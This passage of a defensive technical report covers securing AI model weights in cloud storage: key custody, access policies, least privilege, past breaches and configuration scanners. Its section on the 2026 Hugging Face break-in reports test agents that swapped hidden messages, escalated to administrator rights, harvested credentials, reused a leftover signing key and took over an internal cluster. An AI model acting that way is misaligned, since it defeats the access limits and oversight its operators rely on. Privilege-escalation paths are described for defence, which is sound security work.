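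### Who holds the master key

Encryption gives more protection against misuse when different people control the files and the master key. The options below are ordered roughly from most convenient to most demanding.

| Master key | What it adds | Remaining weakness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own key | Protection for stolen disks | The developer can't set rules for the key or see its use |
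| Developer-managed key in the same account as the weights | A second permission and a record of each use | One powerful administrator may control both the files and the key |
| Developer-managed key in a separate account, under another team | No single administrator can open both | A mistake by the key team can stop every server from loading the model |
| Key on hardware modules reserved for the developer | No sharing of key hardware with other customers | The developer has to keep the modules running |
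| Key held outside the cloud | The developer can cut off the provider's access to the key | An outage at the developer makes the files unreadable, and the provider's machines still handle decrypted weights |

For most developers, moving the master key to a separate account is probably the biggest improvement for the money. A storage account administrator who gives himself permission to read the weights still needs the key team to let him use the master key, so he has to persuade a colleague or break into a second account. The separation works only if he has no administrative rights over the key account, a condition small companies often overlook because the same few people run everything.

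Reserving hardware for one customer's keys adds less protection than it may seem to, because AWS already keeps standard master keys in hardware modules validated under FIPS 140-3, a United States government standard for such devices. Encryption Consulting's *Quick Answer* explains that customers who want their own modules can use CloudHSM, a separate AWS service. The strongest reason to do so is RAND's SL3 requirement to keep keys off machines shared with other organisations.

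Holding the key outside the cloud mainly helps a developer that does not trust the provider. If the developer suspects a problem, it can refuse all further decryption, leaving the provider with files it cannot read. But the developer has to release the key again to serve the model from that provider's machines.

### Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure

In June 2023, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz were scanning the internet for exposed storage when they found a project by Microsoft's AI research division on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project offered free image-recognition models to download through a link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

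Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the entire storage account that held the models. An Azure storage account is a group of file containers, a much smaller unit than an AWS account. This one also held 38 terabytes of private files, 19 times the size of the 2-terabyte model. The files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft mentions any unreleased model weights.

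The link also let its holder change and delete files. The published models were in a format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have replaced them with malicious versions and infected the computers of people who downloaded them.

Wiz reported the problem on 22 June, and Microsoft cancelled the link two days later. By then, a link had been in the public project for almost three years. Microsoft said the exposure involved no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Its own scanning system had already found the link, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Neither company says whether anyone else used the link.

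Microsoft and Wiz disagree about the cause. Microsoft wrote that Azure's link feature had no security flaw and that the employee had shared a link with excessive permissions. Wiz also blamed the feature's design. The user's browser created this type of link from the storage account's master password, called the account key, and Azure kept no record of it, which helped to keep the employee's mistake hidden. Administrators could not list the links in circulation, and they could cancel one only by replacing the account key, which cancelled every other link signed with it. Wiz has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells products that look for such links, but Microsoft also tells customers to be ready to replace the account key after a leak.

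Blocking public access would not have helped, because the storage account was already private. Encryption at rest would not have helped either, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone with a valid link. A private-network rule would have kept Wiz out, but it would also have blocked the people Microsoft had published the models for.

The original link was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone extended it to 2051. An expiry date protects little if the person sharing the files can choose any date. Azure also offered links tied to a user's identity, which lasted at most seven days.

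The setting that disables links signed with the account key would have prevented this exposure. According to Wiz, customers in 2023 had to apply it to each storage account separately, so it was easy to miss an account. With those links disabled, the research team would have needed another way to publish its models. The safest would have been a separate storage account containing only public files, where even a link with excessive permissions could not have exposed private ones.

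## Granting access to people, programs and AI agents

Anyone who found Microsoft's link could open the files without signing in. A request from a named person or program has to pass more checks. Suppose a researcher wants to read a checkpoint of the 2-terabyte model. The developer keeps the weights in one cloud account, the master key in a second and the researchers' machines in a third.

### Following one request

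The researcher signs in and asks to take on a role for testing checkpoints. Every role has a trust policy, which lists who may take it on. If the researcher is on the list, IAM issues temporary credentials, and the researcher's program uses them to request the file. AWS then compares the request with every policy that applies. The checks below follow the order in a draft guide that AWS (2025) published for its European cloud, with the key check added at the end.

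| Decision point | What AWS checks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Are the credentials genuine and still valid? | IAM issued them twenty minutes ago |
| Explicit refusals | Does any policy deny this request? | The bucket denies requests from outside the research network, but this one comes from inside |
| Organisation-wide limits | Do the limits on the researcher's account and the bucket's account leave room for this action? | Both leave room for reading files |
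| Bucket rule | Does the bucket admit this role? | It admits the role to one folder |
| Role | Does the role include this permission? | It includes reading this checkpoint |
| Ceilings | Do the maximum set for the role and any limit on this session include the action? | Both include it |
| Key rule | May this role use the master key to decrypt? | The key team has approved the role |

The network condition is checked as part of a rule, here the bucket's deny rule, rather than as a separate step. Permission to use the key is decided separately in the key's own account, and the key's policy must expressly allow the role.

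Organisation-wide limits don't grant any permissions. AWS says a user can take an action only if the user's own policies and both kinds of organisation-wide limit allow it. The researcher can therefore read only what every layer allows and no rule denies.

That makes an explicit refusal useful in a crisis. If the developer suspects that someone has stolen research credentials, an administrator can add one rule that blocks everything except the inference servers from reading the bucket. The rule overrides the researcher's existing permissions, so the administrator doesn't have to find and remove them first. The next read fails even in a session already under way, because AWS checks permissions on every request.

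Omitting a permission gives weaker protection than explicitly denying it. If the role and the bucket are in the same account, a bucket rule that names the researcher's current session grants the read even if the role's policy, its ceiling and the session limit all omit it. An explicit denial in any of them would still block the request. The developer should therefore write its most important prohibitions as explicit denials, preferably at the organisation level, where the bucket's administrators cannot remove them.

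### How harmless permissions combine

Suppose the developer runs a nightly job that compresses new checkpoints, using a role that can read the bucket. An engineer with permission to edit the job's script and start the job by hand can use it to read the weights. A reviewer who lists everyone with permission to read the bucket will miss this engineer, because neither of the engineer's permissions is for the bucket.

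AWS would apply every rule correctly here, so no error would appear in the logs. The mistake is in the reviewer's list, which should include everyone who can change a program that reads the weights, log in to the machine it runs on, or attach its role to a different program. The developer can then take away one of the engineer's two permissions, or require a colleague to review each change to the script.

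In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI warns that AI agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that reviewers miss when they assess each weakness separately. In a large company, people change roles and scripts every day, so new combinations may become possible within a few months.

### Reaching least privilege

Least privilege means that each person or program has only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Under RAND's 2026 list of controls, developers should limit access to weights by role and privilege, but they can choose how. A practical way to start is to list the permissions each task needs rather than ask people what access they want, because people tend to ask for the access they had in their last job.

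| Task | Sufficient permission | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model questions or test its behaviour | Send prompts to a running copy | Most staff |
| Serve customers | Read the released version | Inference servers |
| Train the model further | Read one checkpoint, write new ones to one folder | The training job |
| Study the model's inner workings | Run approved tools next to the weights | A research job behind a restricted interface |
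| Supply a new data centre | Read one version, write to one approved destination | A transfer job, after two people approve it |
| Clear out old checkpoints | Delete, without reading | A clean-up program |

In this table, no person needs permission to read the files for everyday work, because staff run the model through programs that read them. This separation fails if the same staff can log in to the inference server as administrators or change its software, so the developer has to restrict those permissions as tightly as permission to read the files.

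Some work still requires a person to open the files, such as repairing a damaged checkpoint. For this, the developer can replace standing access, which works at any hour, with short sessions. The researcher states the reason and the checkpoint, someone else approves, and the permission expires by itself. Compare 500 people with standing access and 12 people who each have four two-hour sessions in a 30-day month:

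500 people × 24 hours × 30 days = 360,000 person-hours

12 people × 4 sessions × 2 hours = 96 person-hours

That is a 3,750-fold reduction, most of it from the time limit. Cutting the group to 12 but leaving their access permanent would give 8,640 person-hours, while keeping all 500 people and limiting each to four sessions would give 4,000. The shorter hours help more against a thief with a stolen password, but the smaller group matters more against a disloyal employee, who can wait for the next session.

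Fewer person-hours of access mean less opportunity for theft, but the risk doesn't fall in the same proportion. At ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy the 2-terabyte model four times in a two-hour session. An intruder who already controls the researcher's laptop can also wait for the researcher to obtain approval. Short sessions therefore need a limit on outgoing data as well.

Sign-in is another weak point because attackers often deceive staff with fake sign-in pages. A hardware security key is a small device that defeats most of these pages. During sign-in, the real site sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the site's web address, using a secret that never leaves the device. A fake page has a different address, so the signature it collects won't work at the real site. The developer should require these devices for everyone who can read the weights or change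 permissions, and give each person a spare. Without spares, people who lose their devices will call the help desk to regain access, and impostors will call pretending to be them.

The device protects only sign-in, so it would not have disabled the employees' tokens that the Hacktron researchers used at OpenAI.

Programs cannot press a button on a device, so many companies give them a permanent password in a configuration file. These passwords end up in backups, in shared code and on laptops. The cloud provider can instead give each machine temporary credentials for its role and replace them automatically before they expire. Nobody has to store a password, and a copied credential stops working within hours, but an intruder who controls the machine can still collect each new credential.

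Permissions also pile up over time. The developer should regularly check which permissions each role has used, say over the past 90 days, and remove the others. AWS does not log file reads by default, so a permission that a program uses every night can look unused. A 90-day period may also miss the yearly exercise in which the company restores a model from backup. The developer should therefore ask the team that owns the role before removing a permission, and should have a quick way to give it back, because teams otherwise learn to request more than they need.

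### Emergency access and the people who run the system

If the sign-in service is down, nobody can obtain a session, including the engineers who could repair it. Companies therefore keep emergency identities that do not depend on that service. A company should have at least two, each with its own hardware key in a locked safe, and a different person should be responsible for each safe. Any use should alert the security team immediately, and afterwards the team should review what happened and replace the credentials. The company also has to rehearse using them, because a credential that nobody has tried for two years may no longer work.

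The emergency identity for the storage account should be able to restore other people's access but not decrypt weights. This requires the key team to keep a separate emergency identity. The separation slows recovery when both accounts fail together.

Administrators of the access system can give themselves any permission it controls, so a list of people who can reach the weights should include them as well as the researchers with sessions. It should also include help-desk staff who can reset an administrator's sign-in and anyone who can add people to a group with access to the weights. At a small company, these people may be most of the technical staff.

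Several measures reduce that power. Administrators can submit permission changes as written proposals that a colleague must approve. AWS's permissions boundaries let a research team create its own roles, but only with permissions up to a limit the security team has set. Organisation-wide limits restrict the administrators of individual accounts, but they do not apply to the management account, from which the company runs the whole organisation. The developer should keep weights and ordinary programs out of that account and let very few people sign in to it.

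### The Capital One breach

In 2019, an over-permissive role led to one of the largest thefts of bank customers' data. The bank was Capital One, a US company that stored its data with AWS. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, filed in Seattle that July, an intruder used a misconfigured firewall, a program that filtered web traffic, to obtain the credentials of a role associated with the firewall. The intruder then used the role to list more than 700 folders or buckets and copy files from the bank's storage.

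According to Capital One, the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of them credit card applicants. The intrusion happened in March, and the bank learned of it in July, when an outsider emailed that its data appeared to be on a code-sharing site. In 2022, a jury convicted Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, of wire fraud and computer intrusion.

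The firewall did not need to read credit card applications to inspect web traffic. According to the complaint, Capital One said the role was not normally used to list buckets, and a review of access records should catch an unused permission like this. With a narrower role, the same web flaw would have exposed much less.

Encryption did not protect the data either. Capital One said that it encrypted its data as standard, but that the intruder's access also allowed the intruder to decrypt it. A separate rule letting only the programs that process applications use the master key might have prevented this.

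In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million. It found that the bank had not assessed the risks effectively before moving its systems to the cloud, and criticised its network controls, protection against data loss and handling of alerts. The regulator thus attributed the problems with the role and the firewall to how the bank had managed its move.

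A model developer's equivalent of Capital One's firewall is the web server that receives customers' prompts. It needs permission to pass prompts to the model but not to read the weight files. If the same machine both receives prompts and reads the weight files, a flaw in the public part of the service may expose the weights.

### AI agents with credentials

Developers now let AI agents write code, start training jobs and run tests, all of which require credentials. An agent often uses the credentials of the employee who started it. If that employee has a two-hour session to read a checkpoint, the agent can also read the checkpoint during that session, and only the employee's name appears in the log.

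Agents also quickly cancel out the reduction in exposure from short sessions. If 200 agents run around the clock with a role that can read the checkpoint, they add 144,000 hours of exposure a month, 1,500 times the 96 hours from the 12 researchers. Each agent should therefore have its own identity, with permissions for one task that expire when the task ends, and should never inherit all of its user's permissions.

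The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case of agents misusing and acquiring credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal store and deliberately gave many of them the same credential for it.

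From May, some agents also used the store to leave notes for one another, with the shared credential and without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents found a flaw that let them use this credential to gain administrator rights over the store. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared one from new work. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

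Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one at Redwood Research wrote the independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found that the agents could post messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. Least privilege for the credential would not have stopped the messages, because a permitted action had a side effect that other agents could see.

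The agents reached the internet through another unknown flaw and found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public, including 14 in a single dataset. Flaws in Hugging Face's systems then let the agents run programs on its servers and collect more powerful credentials there. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intruder harvested cloud and cluster credentials. The company revoked and replaced those credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters.

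A narrow role limited what one agent could access but did not stop the group. That agent obtained the temporary credentials of a Hugging Face server and could read information about the server, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets. Other agents reached secrets by different routes.

On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster at OpenAI. They obtained tokens associated with the company's services for storing secrets and managing cloud identities, and used them to open connections that potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. This is the most worrying part of the incident for the protection of weights, because an intruder who can change identities and permissions may be able to grant itself access to files it could not read before.

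The table lists the main kinds of access and the limits relevant to each. The assessments in the last column are inferences from the two reports.

| Access the agents had or obtained | Relevant limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| One credential shared by many agents | A separate credential for each run | Easier to trace and revoke, but the messages would have continued |
| Anonymous access tokens valid for a year | Named tokens that expire with the task | Less time to use a token, unless agents can request more |
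| The key that signs the store's administrator tokens | Keep the key in separate hardware and replace it after an intrusion | Agents could not carry the key off and make tokens later |
| Credentials of one Hugging Face server | A role limited to that server's work | Blocked some requests during the attack |
| Tokens for OpenAI's secrets and identity services | No such tokens on machines that test agents can reach | Taking over the cluster would not lead on to the access system |

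Revoking credentials may not be enough if someone has obtained the signing key. Agents obtained it on 13 July. Six days later, agents in a separate test, running a different model, found the stored key material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator token. Revoking the old tokens could not prevent this as long as the store accepted the old key.

Someone also has to be willing to withdraw access. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the agents' activity in the package store, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

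By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped work with the model family mainly responsible and locked down its weights. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint, a little-used one that the first search in its emergency response had missed. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

The evidence about OpenAI's internal permissions comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at the company and read the agents' messages and reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the compromise from their review. Hugging Face's account supports the part of OpenAI's account that concerns Hugging Face's systems.

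OpenAI concludes that least privilege is as vital as ever but that no single control is fully reliable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a stronger claim from researchers, that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July events give this claim some support, because a permission works only as long as the software enforcing it does, and the agents repeatedly found previously unknown flaws in that software.

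Developers can also try to make agents less inclined to break rules. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's public products. It also tested a second model that automatically reviews actions requiring elevated permissions before they run, and found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each test run OpenAI examined. Both results are preliminary and come from the company's own experiments after the fact. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and with that many, even a rare tendency can produce an incident.

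Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that nearly all the organisations that advised the US standards agency NIST on agent security wanted additions to existing security frameworks rather than a separate set of rules. That seems right for permissions, because an agent can have a role, a session and a limit on its permissions just as a person can. However, the developer should assume that an agent will try every permission it has, including those that a busy employee would never notice.

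If some agents have no task that involves the weights, the developer can set an organisation-wide policy that denies all their roles any read of the weights bucket and any use of its encryption key. The policy would still block these agents if someone later made a mistake in a bucket rule. The developer has to manage the policy from an account whose credentials never appear on the machines where agents run, because an agent that took over such a machine could use those credentials to remove the policy.

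## Checking configurations with checklists and automated scanners

A rule that keeps AI agents away from the weights works only while it stays in place, and engineers add roles, buckets and exceptions every day. A large cloud organisation has more settings than anyone can read, so companies write down the intended settings and run a configuration scanner, a program that compares them with the actual ones.

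### Benchmarks and Controls

Many of the written rules come from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit organisation that publishes both Benchmarks and Controls. A CIS Benchmark gives exact settings for one product or cloud service. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues, 2026) counts 131 recommendations in the Benchmark for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers. The CIS Controls are general practices for a whole organisation, such as keeping an inventory of devices or closing the accounts of people who leave. They consist of 153 safeguards, according to Government Technology, and 56 of those form a basic group that CIS recommends to everyone.

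A program can check much of a Benchmark, because the settings give a yes-or-no answer to questions such as whether a bucket is open to the public. Many of the Controls need a person to judge them, for example whether training has taught staff to recognise a fake sign-in page. A company that claims to "follow CIS" should therefore say which list it means. CIS wrote neither list for model weights, and a Benchmark has the same requirements for a bucket that holds a frontier model as for one that holds routine files.

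### From a checklist item to a repair

The CIS Benchmark for AWS tells customers to switch on the block on public access for their storage buckets. A scanner needs this as a rule with no room for interpretation. The block consists of four settings, and AWS applies whichever is stricter, the bucket's setting or the account's, so the rule has to read both:

```
for every bucket:
    for each of the four public-access settings:
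        count it as on if the bucket OR its account has it on
    PASS if all four are on, otherwise FAIL
```

Suppose a test team's bucket holds a copy of the 2-terabyte model, and one of the four settings is off for both the bucket and the account. The scanner reports a finding that lists the bucket, the setting and the Benchmark item. An engineer turns the setting on and runs the scanner again. If the company defines its cloud configuration in code, the engineer has to make the change there too, or the next deployment may restore the old value.

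A rule that read only the bucket's own settings would raise a false alarm for every bucket that relies on the account-wide block. The number of findings also depends on how a tool divides the item into rules. The rule database of the security company Aqua has a separate rule for each of the four settings, so one unprotected bucket can produce four failures in one tool and one in another.

A bucket that lets one named outside account read the weights still passes, since AWS does not count it as public.

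### How scanners work

A scanner for live accounts signs in with its own role, retrieves lists of buckets, keys, roles and networks through the provider's APIs, and saves the results. It then applies its rules to this snapshot. *SkyEye* (2025) describes ScoutSuite, an open-source scanner for several clouds, as strong at such static checks but weaker at finding unknown paths through an account.

Other scanners check proposed configuration changes and can reject them before deployment. Many companies define their cloud in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code, and a program such as Terraform creates the buckets and permissions that the files describe. A scanner can read these files directly, which requires no access to the cloud, or read the plan that Terraform generates from them. Cankurt explains that scanning the plan gives more accurate results because Terraform has filled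 in the variables, but that producing the plan requires cloud credentials.

Checking the code doesn't reveal changes someone later makes by hand. The difference between the code and the live settings is called drift, and as Invicti points out, only a scan of the live environment detects it. A daily scan can still miss a bucket that an engineer opens for two hours at lunchtime, which is long enough to copy the 2-terabyte model over a fast connection. The developer should therefore also trigger a check whenever someone changes a weight bucket, its key or a role that can reach them.

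Some tools automatically fix the problems they find. Automatic fixes suit settings with one right answer, such as the public-access block on a weight bucket. Removing a permission is riskier because an inference server may need it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a tool that proposes permissions to revoke, lets a person review the list, and can undo the change.

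Language models can also write repairs, but the results so far call for caution. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), models wrote Terraform code and revised it using the findings of two scanners, Checkov and Trivy. Claude Opus 4, by then an old model, raised its compliance with Checkov's rules from 8.5 to only 20.8 percent. The models fixed local faults better than missing encryption, permissions or logging, which require decisions about the whole design. *TerraProbe* (2026) examines the "deceptive fix", which removes a scanner's finding without making the system trustworthy. A person should therefore review a generated repair even when the next scan is clean.

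### Permissions as a graph

Checking one setting at a time would miss the engineer from the earlier example, who cannot read the bucket but can edit a nightly job that does. To find such cases, a tool has to treat the account as a graph, with points for people, programs and roles, and arrows for the ways permissions can pass between them.

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, identify five kinds of ways someone can gain permissions in AWS: requesting more, having another service assign them, inheriting them by joining a group or taking on a role, changing code that runs with them, or taking over another identity's credentials. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 patterns by which permissions spread.

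Their tool then works out what each identity effectively holds. If A(x) is the set of permissions that x has, and permissions can flow from y to x, each round of the calculation replaces A(x) with:

A(x) ∪ A(y)

The tool repeats this for every open arrow until nothing changes. It must stop, because the sets only grow and the number of permissions is finite. It also checks whether any permission an identity now holds would let that identity open another arrow, and if so continues from there.

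In the example, the engineer starts with permission to edit the job's script and start the job, which opens an arrow from the job's role to the engineer. One round later, the engineer's set also contains "read checkpoints" and "use the master key", and the tool reports a path to the weights. The calculation finished within 40 seconds on Hu and Khurshid's largest real case, which had 251 identities and other entities and almost 28,000 connections.

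A simpler tool can miss a dangerous combination of permissions even when it has a check for it. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* explains that some tools examine one policy at a time, so they don't flag a person who gets part of the combination from one policy and the rest from another.

### What different tools detect

The tools in this table do different jobs, so a developer will probably need more than one. Google's Security Command Center and Microsoft's Defender for Cloud do similar work to AWS's own services.

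| Tool | What it reads | What it is good at | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkov (open) | Terraform and similar code | Unsafe or missing settings before deployment | Changes someone makes by hand later |
| Prowler (open) | Live settings | Comparing an account with benchmarks; known ways to gain permissions | Combinations that none of its checks describes |
| PMapper (open) | Live identities, roles and policies | Chains in which one identity takes on another | Access gained by editing a program, according to Hu and Khurshid |
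| AWS Config and Security Hub | Live settings and the history of changes | Drift and benchmark failures | Copies outside AWS |
| AWS IAM Access Analyzer | Rules on buckets, keys and roles | Showing who outside the organisation, or inside it for selected resources, has access | People who can change a program that has access |

The cloud provider's own scanning services pick up changes quickly and need no outside supplier, but a developer that serves a model from three clouds has to combine three sets of results. None of these tools will find a copy of the weights on a laptop.

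### How many faults scanners find

Krieger and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent tests. They took 79 recommendations for Kubernetes, mostly from eight published guidelines, and wrote 241 configuration files that each contained one deliberate fault. Then they ran ten scanners on the files, using each scanner's standard rules.

The best scanner, KICS, detected 54 percent of the 79 faults. Trivy detected 53 percent, and the weakest scanner detected 24 percent. The scoring was lenient, since a scanner received credit if it caught at least one of several versions of the same fault. Having more rules didn't guarantee better results, as Kubescape found fewer faults with 262 rules than Polaris did with 44.

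The results for access permissions matter most for weights, and every scanner tested missed more than half of the permission faults. According to the paper's text, no scanner found more than 40 percent of them, but its results table shows that KICS found 12 of 26, or 46 percent.

The test has limits. All the scanners were open tools or had open components, and three of the four researchers work for Dynatrace, a software company. Faults planted in small files may be easier to find than real ones. The test also concerns Kubernetes, so the percentages may not apply to storage buckets.

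False alarms are also a problem. For a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, Bin Bari (2026) tested three scanners and four language models on Terraform code for AWS.

| Tool | Real faults found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tfsec | 93% | 49% |
| Checkov | 88% | 39% |
| Terrascan | 52% | 38% |
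| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with examples | 94% | 41% |

About half the alarms from even the best scanner, Tfsec, were false. The test probably overstates Tfsec's performance, because the thesis took its definition of a fault from the rule database of Aqua, which makes Tfsec. Cankurt notes that Trivy has since replaced Tfsec and uses the same rules. The language model found about as many faults as Tfsec but raised roughly 120 false alarms, compared with Tfsec's 80, so it seems better suited to supplementing the scanner than replacing it.

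*IntelliSA* (2026) attributes many false alarms to rules that match too broadly. Other alarms are correct but harmless. *Shifting Cloud Security Left* gives the example of a public bucket that holds the images for a company's website. Engineers can mark such a case as an exception in the code so that the scanner skips it. For weight buckets, a second person should approve each exception and it should expire, since an exception written for harmless files may still apply after someone has stored a checkpoint there. Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure lasted longer because the company had dismissed a correct finding as a false alarm.

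A scanner can also report no problems when some exist. *Compared to What?* (2026) ran three scanners on 1,196 generated configurations and found that the scanners' output "degrades silently" when they cannot parse a file. Trivy shows only failures by default, according to CodeNote's *Detecting Terraform Misconfigurations with Trivy*, whereas Checkov also lists the checks that passed. It is safest to record how many files and buckets each scan covered and to raise an alarm if either number falls.

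Tests of tools that search for hidden routes to more permissions give less consistent results. Hu and Khurshid tested three open tools on 500 synthetic cases, on a public set of 31 and on two real company configurations:

| Tool | Missed, 500 synthetic cases | Missed, 31 public cases | Missed, 2 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | both |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | both |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | both |

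Their own tool missed none. But they also designed the synthetic cases, which may favour the tool, and they used only two real configurations. Still, the real cases involved paths of five or more steps, which a large developer is likely to have.

The same tool can score very differently on the public cases depending on who tests it. Unit 42 ran version 1.1.5 of PMapper on the 31 cases and reported that it detected 77 percent. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* ran the same version on a 32-case edition of the collection and reported 44 percent. The testers must have set up the tool or counted successes differently.

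The haitmg.pl comparison has a further problem, which it discloses. Its author makes one of the five scanners, and 25 of the 57 test paths come from that scanner's own catalogue. Prowler found 65 percent of all 57 paths, fewer than his tool, but it found 31 of the 32 paths from elsewhere, while his tool found 28. A developer choosing a scanner should give little weight to a single published score and should test the candidates on a copy of its own permissions.

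### A score of 99.2 percent

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 checks across its accounts, and 99.2 percent pass:

10,000 × 0.008 = 80 failures

The figures in this breakdown are invented:

| Failures | What they concern |
|---|---|
| 62 | Missing labels and similar faults on harmless resources |
| 15 | Excessive permissions in accounts with no connection to the weights |
| 2 | Access to the machine that compresses checkpoints, but only after another step |
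| 1 | Every program in the research account can take on a role that reads and decrypts the weights |

The score would still be 99.2 percent if that last failure were one more missing label. A team trying to raise the score will start with the 62 easy repairs, which bring it to 99.82 percent but leave the weights exposed. Repairing the one failure that exposes the weights raises the score only to 99.21 percent.

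Severity ratings from the scanner don't solve this problem. Krieger and colleagues found that one tool rated a missing protection on a container's files 0.1 out of 10, while another rated it 9.5. For 20 of the 79 faults, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least five points. The tools agreed most on access permissions, but a general scanner still doesn't identify which bucket holds the model.

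### Rules for weight stores

The developer has to supply that knowledge. It can label every bucket that holds weights and every key that decrypts them, then write stricter rules for those resources alone. The rules below follow from the storage and access measures described earlier.

| Rule | Fails if |
|---|---|
| Approved readers | The identities that can read and decrypt the weights, directly or through a chain, differ from an approved list |
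| Separate control | One identity can administer both the bucket and the key |
| Private network | The bucket lacks an explicit denial for requests from outside the named network |
| Logged reads | CloudTrail does not record reads of individual files in this bucket |
| Approved copies | A replication rule points to an account that is not on the list |
| Agents | The organisation-wide denial does not cover a role that AI agents use |
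| Unlisted stores | A bucket holds more than 100 gigabytes and is missing from the inventory |

Most standard rules check for a known bad value. The first rule here compares what exists with a list of what should exist, so it also catches mistakes that nobody foresaw. It needs more upkeep because each new research job fails the check until someone approves it. The last rule helps catch forgotten copies, which probably have no labels. It will flag many ordinary datasets at first, and the 100-gigabyte limit is only a starting point.

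In code, the first rule might look like this:

```
approved = list kept by the security team
actual   = every identity that can, directly or through a chain,
           read files in a weight bucket AND use its key
FAIL for each identity in actual that is not in approved
```

These rules should have the same protection as the settings they check. Anyone who can add a name to the approved list can stop the scanner from flagging an account that shouldn't have access to the weights, so changes to the list need a second person's approval.

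The developer can then use the graph to rank the findings. It marks the weight buckets as destinations and chooses the starting points that concern it, such as the public internet, an ordinary employee's laptop, a supplier's account and the machines that run agents. Findings that complete a path from any of these to both the files and the key rank first. Findings that leave such a path one step short rank second, and the rest can wait.

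Tools that look mainly for routes to administrator rights use a different order from this one. Datadog Security Labs argues that a path from one ordinary identity to another still matters if the second can read sensitive data that the first cannot. The most important failure in the table of 80 may therefore not involve an administrator.

The developer should also test whether its rules work. Datadog offers deliberately vulnerable set-ups called Pathfinding Labs, which a company can install in a test account to check whether its scanner detects them. The developer could add its own, such as a bucket that has the weights label and contains a large dummy file, and open a path to it once a month.

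### How much of the threat is visible in the settings

Even good rules can check only what appears in the settings. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors can be used to estimate how much they miss. RAND did not sort the list by what a scanner can observe, so the count below is this report's own and rests on judgement. "Yes" means the settings show most of the weakness. "Partly" means they show a condition that helps the attack, while other conditions lie outside the settings.

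| Category | Vectors | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
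| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **38** | **2** | **11** | **25** |

The two clear cases are misconfiguration and the expansion of existing access through permissions. The 11 partial ones are:

- flaws for which a patch exists, and reported flaws without a full patch, where the settings may show which version is running
- social engineering and password guessing, where they show whether sign-in requires a second proof of identity
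- exposed credentials, if someone has written them into infrastructure code
- weaknesses in encryption or authentication, if an outdated method is still switched on
- additional copies and alternative ways to sign in, if they are in the cloud accounts
- wiretaps, where the settings show whether connections must be encrypted
- outside code in the company's own software, and suppliers with access to information, where the code and the permissions reveal some of the dependence

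Someone else might classify a few entries differently. Side-channel attacks count as "no" here, although a scan can show whether a machine is shared with other customers. Bribery also counts as "no". A scan can list the people an attacker might bribe, but their permissions are correct, so no rule fails.

A scan can therefore observe about a third of the vectors, 13 of 38, on a generous count. This doesn't mean that scanning removes a third of the risk, because the vectors are not equally likely. Amateurs can exploit misconfigurations and stray copies, but they can't carry out a military takeover. For a developer worried about OC1 and OC2, the vectors a scan can observe are probably the larger part of the problem. A developer worried about bribed employees or foreign agencies needs other defences for most of the vectors.

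### What CIS claims for its Controls

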